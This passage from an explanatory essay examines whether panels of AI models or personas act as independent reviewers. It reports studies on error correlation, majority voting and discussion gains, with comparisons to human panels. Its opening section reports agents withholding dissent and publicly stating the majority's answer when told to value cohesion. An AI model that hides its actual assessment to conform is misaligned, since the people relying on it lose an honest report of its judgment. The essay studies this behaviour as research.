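Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on a hidden-profile task. Agents withheld dissent more often when told to value cohesion than when told to answer honestly. The further a team's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less the team gained from discussion. Two of three other benchmarks showed the same pattern, and the results on the third were unclear.

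To test whether withholding was the cause, the study fixed how often agents withheld their private answers. Making every dissenting agent state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Making every agent state its private answer increased the gain for only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answers publicly and privately.

Speaking up was not enough if agents then adopted the majority's answer or shared only clues that supported their own answer, and models that reasoned before answering did both. Although weaker, GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion.

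The names of these rates suggest more than the researchers measured. An agent persuaded by a good argument would count as withholding dissent and then internalising the majority's answer. Mansuri and colleagues also warn that a private answer may not reflect anything the model believes.

### Why personas are not independent reviewers

Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to have the same gaps in knowledge. A persona can change which details a copy looks for and how readily it objects, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security specialists with five identical superforecasters in the malware pilot, the panels' estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points on average.

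In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 the roles of sceptic, advocate and subject expert. The copies judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, then read each other's arguments and judged again. The second round added few new arguments, and the copies' errors were strongly correlated. Ji also rewrote the roles, but the panel still got 49 of 120 test claims wrong under every version.

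The copies' first-round confidence barely helped to identify the right answers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher first-round confidence about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion this rose to 61%. Answers with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time, slightly less often than those with 60–70% confidence.

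More distinctive personas may help a little. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) reports that, on a task of judging which stories are similar, one set of personas had a 19% lower correlation between errors than another and gained more from voting. But these personas were less accurate individually, and the two sets' votes were about equally accurate, at 75.3% and 76.0%. If the correlation started at 0.8, a 19% fall would mean that a panel of any size could be equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent reviewers, up from 1.25.

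### Different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies helps more, but they are not independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula from the case for averaging, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar tasks, the best model beat the vote. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

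The models' forecasting errors seem to be even more closely related. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for human forecasters. Part of this correlation would occur with any forecasters. If two people both give a 50% chance to an event that then happens, both are 50 points too low, even if they used entirely different evidence. The comparison would be fair only if the human forecasters had answered the same questions as the models.

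Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

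A majority vote can also discard right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Reporting every first answer would keep those right answers visible, but someone would still have to identify them.

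### How far the results apply to people

The closest a human panel comes to identical copies is a group of reviewers who trained together and read the same briefing, and even they have different experiences to draw on. Human annotators have between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes by Kohli's measure, about twice the models' figure. However, the measure counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the majority of 100 people, which may favour the human annotators. If human errors are less alike than models' errors, averaging and discussion should both help a human panel more than a panel of models.

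People may also keep more of their initial disagreement than some models do. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the human experts kept about three-quarters of their initial spread in the second round, by Lorenz and Fritz's measure. Opus 4.1's personas kept about two-fifths, and GPT-5.1's personas barely disagreed in the first round.

Speaking order also seems to affect AI and human panels differently. Ji's panel tended to lean towards the first speaker's role, while the trial with 2,797 conference reviewers found no sign that the first speaker influenced decisions. The human reviewers had no assigned roles, which may explain some of the difference.

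Models don't have careers or friendships to protect, so an instruction to value cohesion is at best a rough imitation of the pressure on a junior engineer whose boss has just spoken. Still, Mansuri and colleagues' results point in the same direction as the human experiment in which groups primed to think critically did much better than groups primed to seek consensus. Both offer some support for telling reviewers that disagreement is welcome.

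In all three discussion experiments, the models answered before they talked, so the experiments did not test whether recording answers first improves a group's accuracy. Researchers could test this cheaply by having half of the teams of models start the discussion without answering first. They would then need to repeat the experiment with people.
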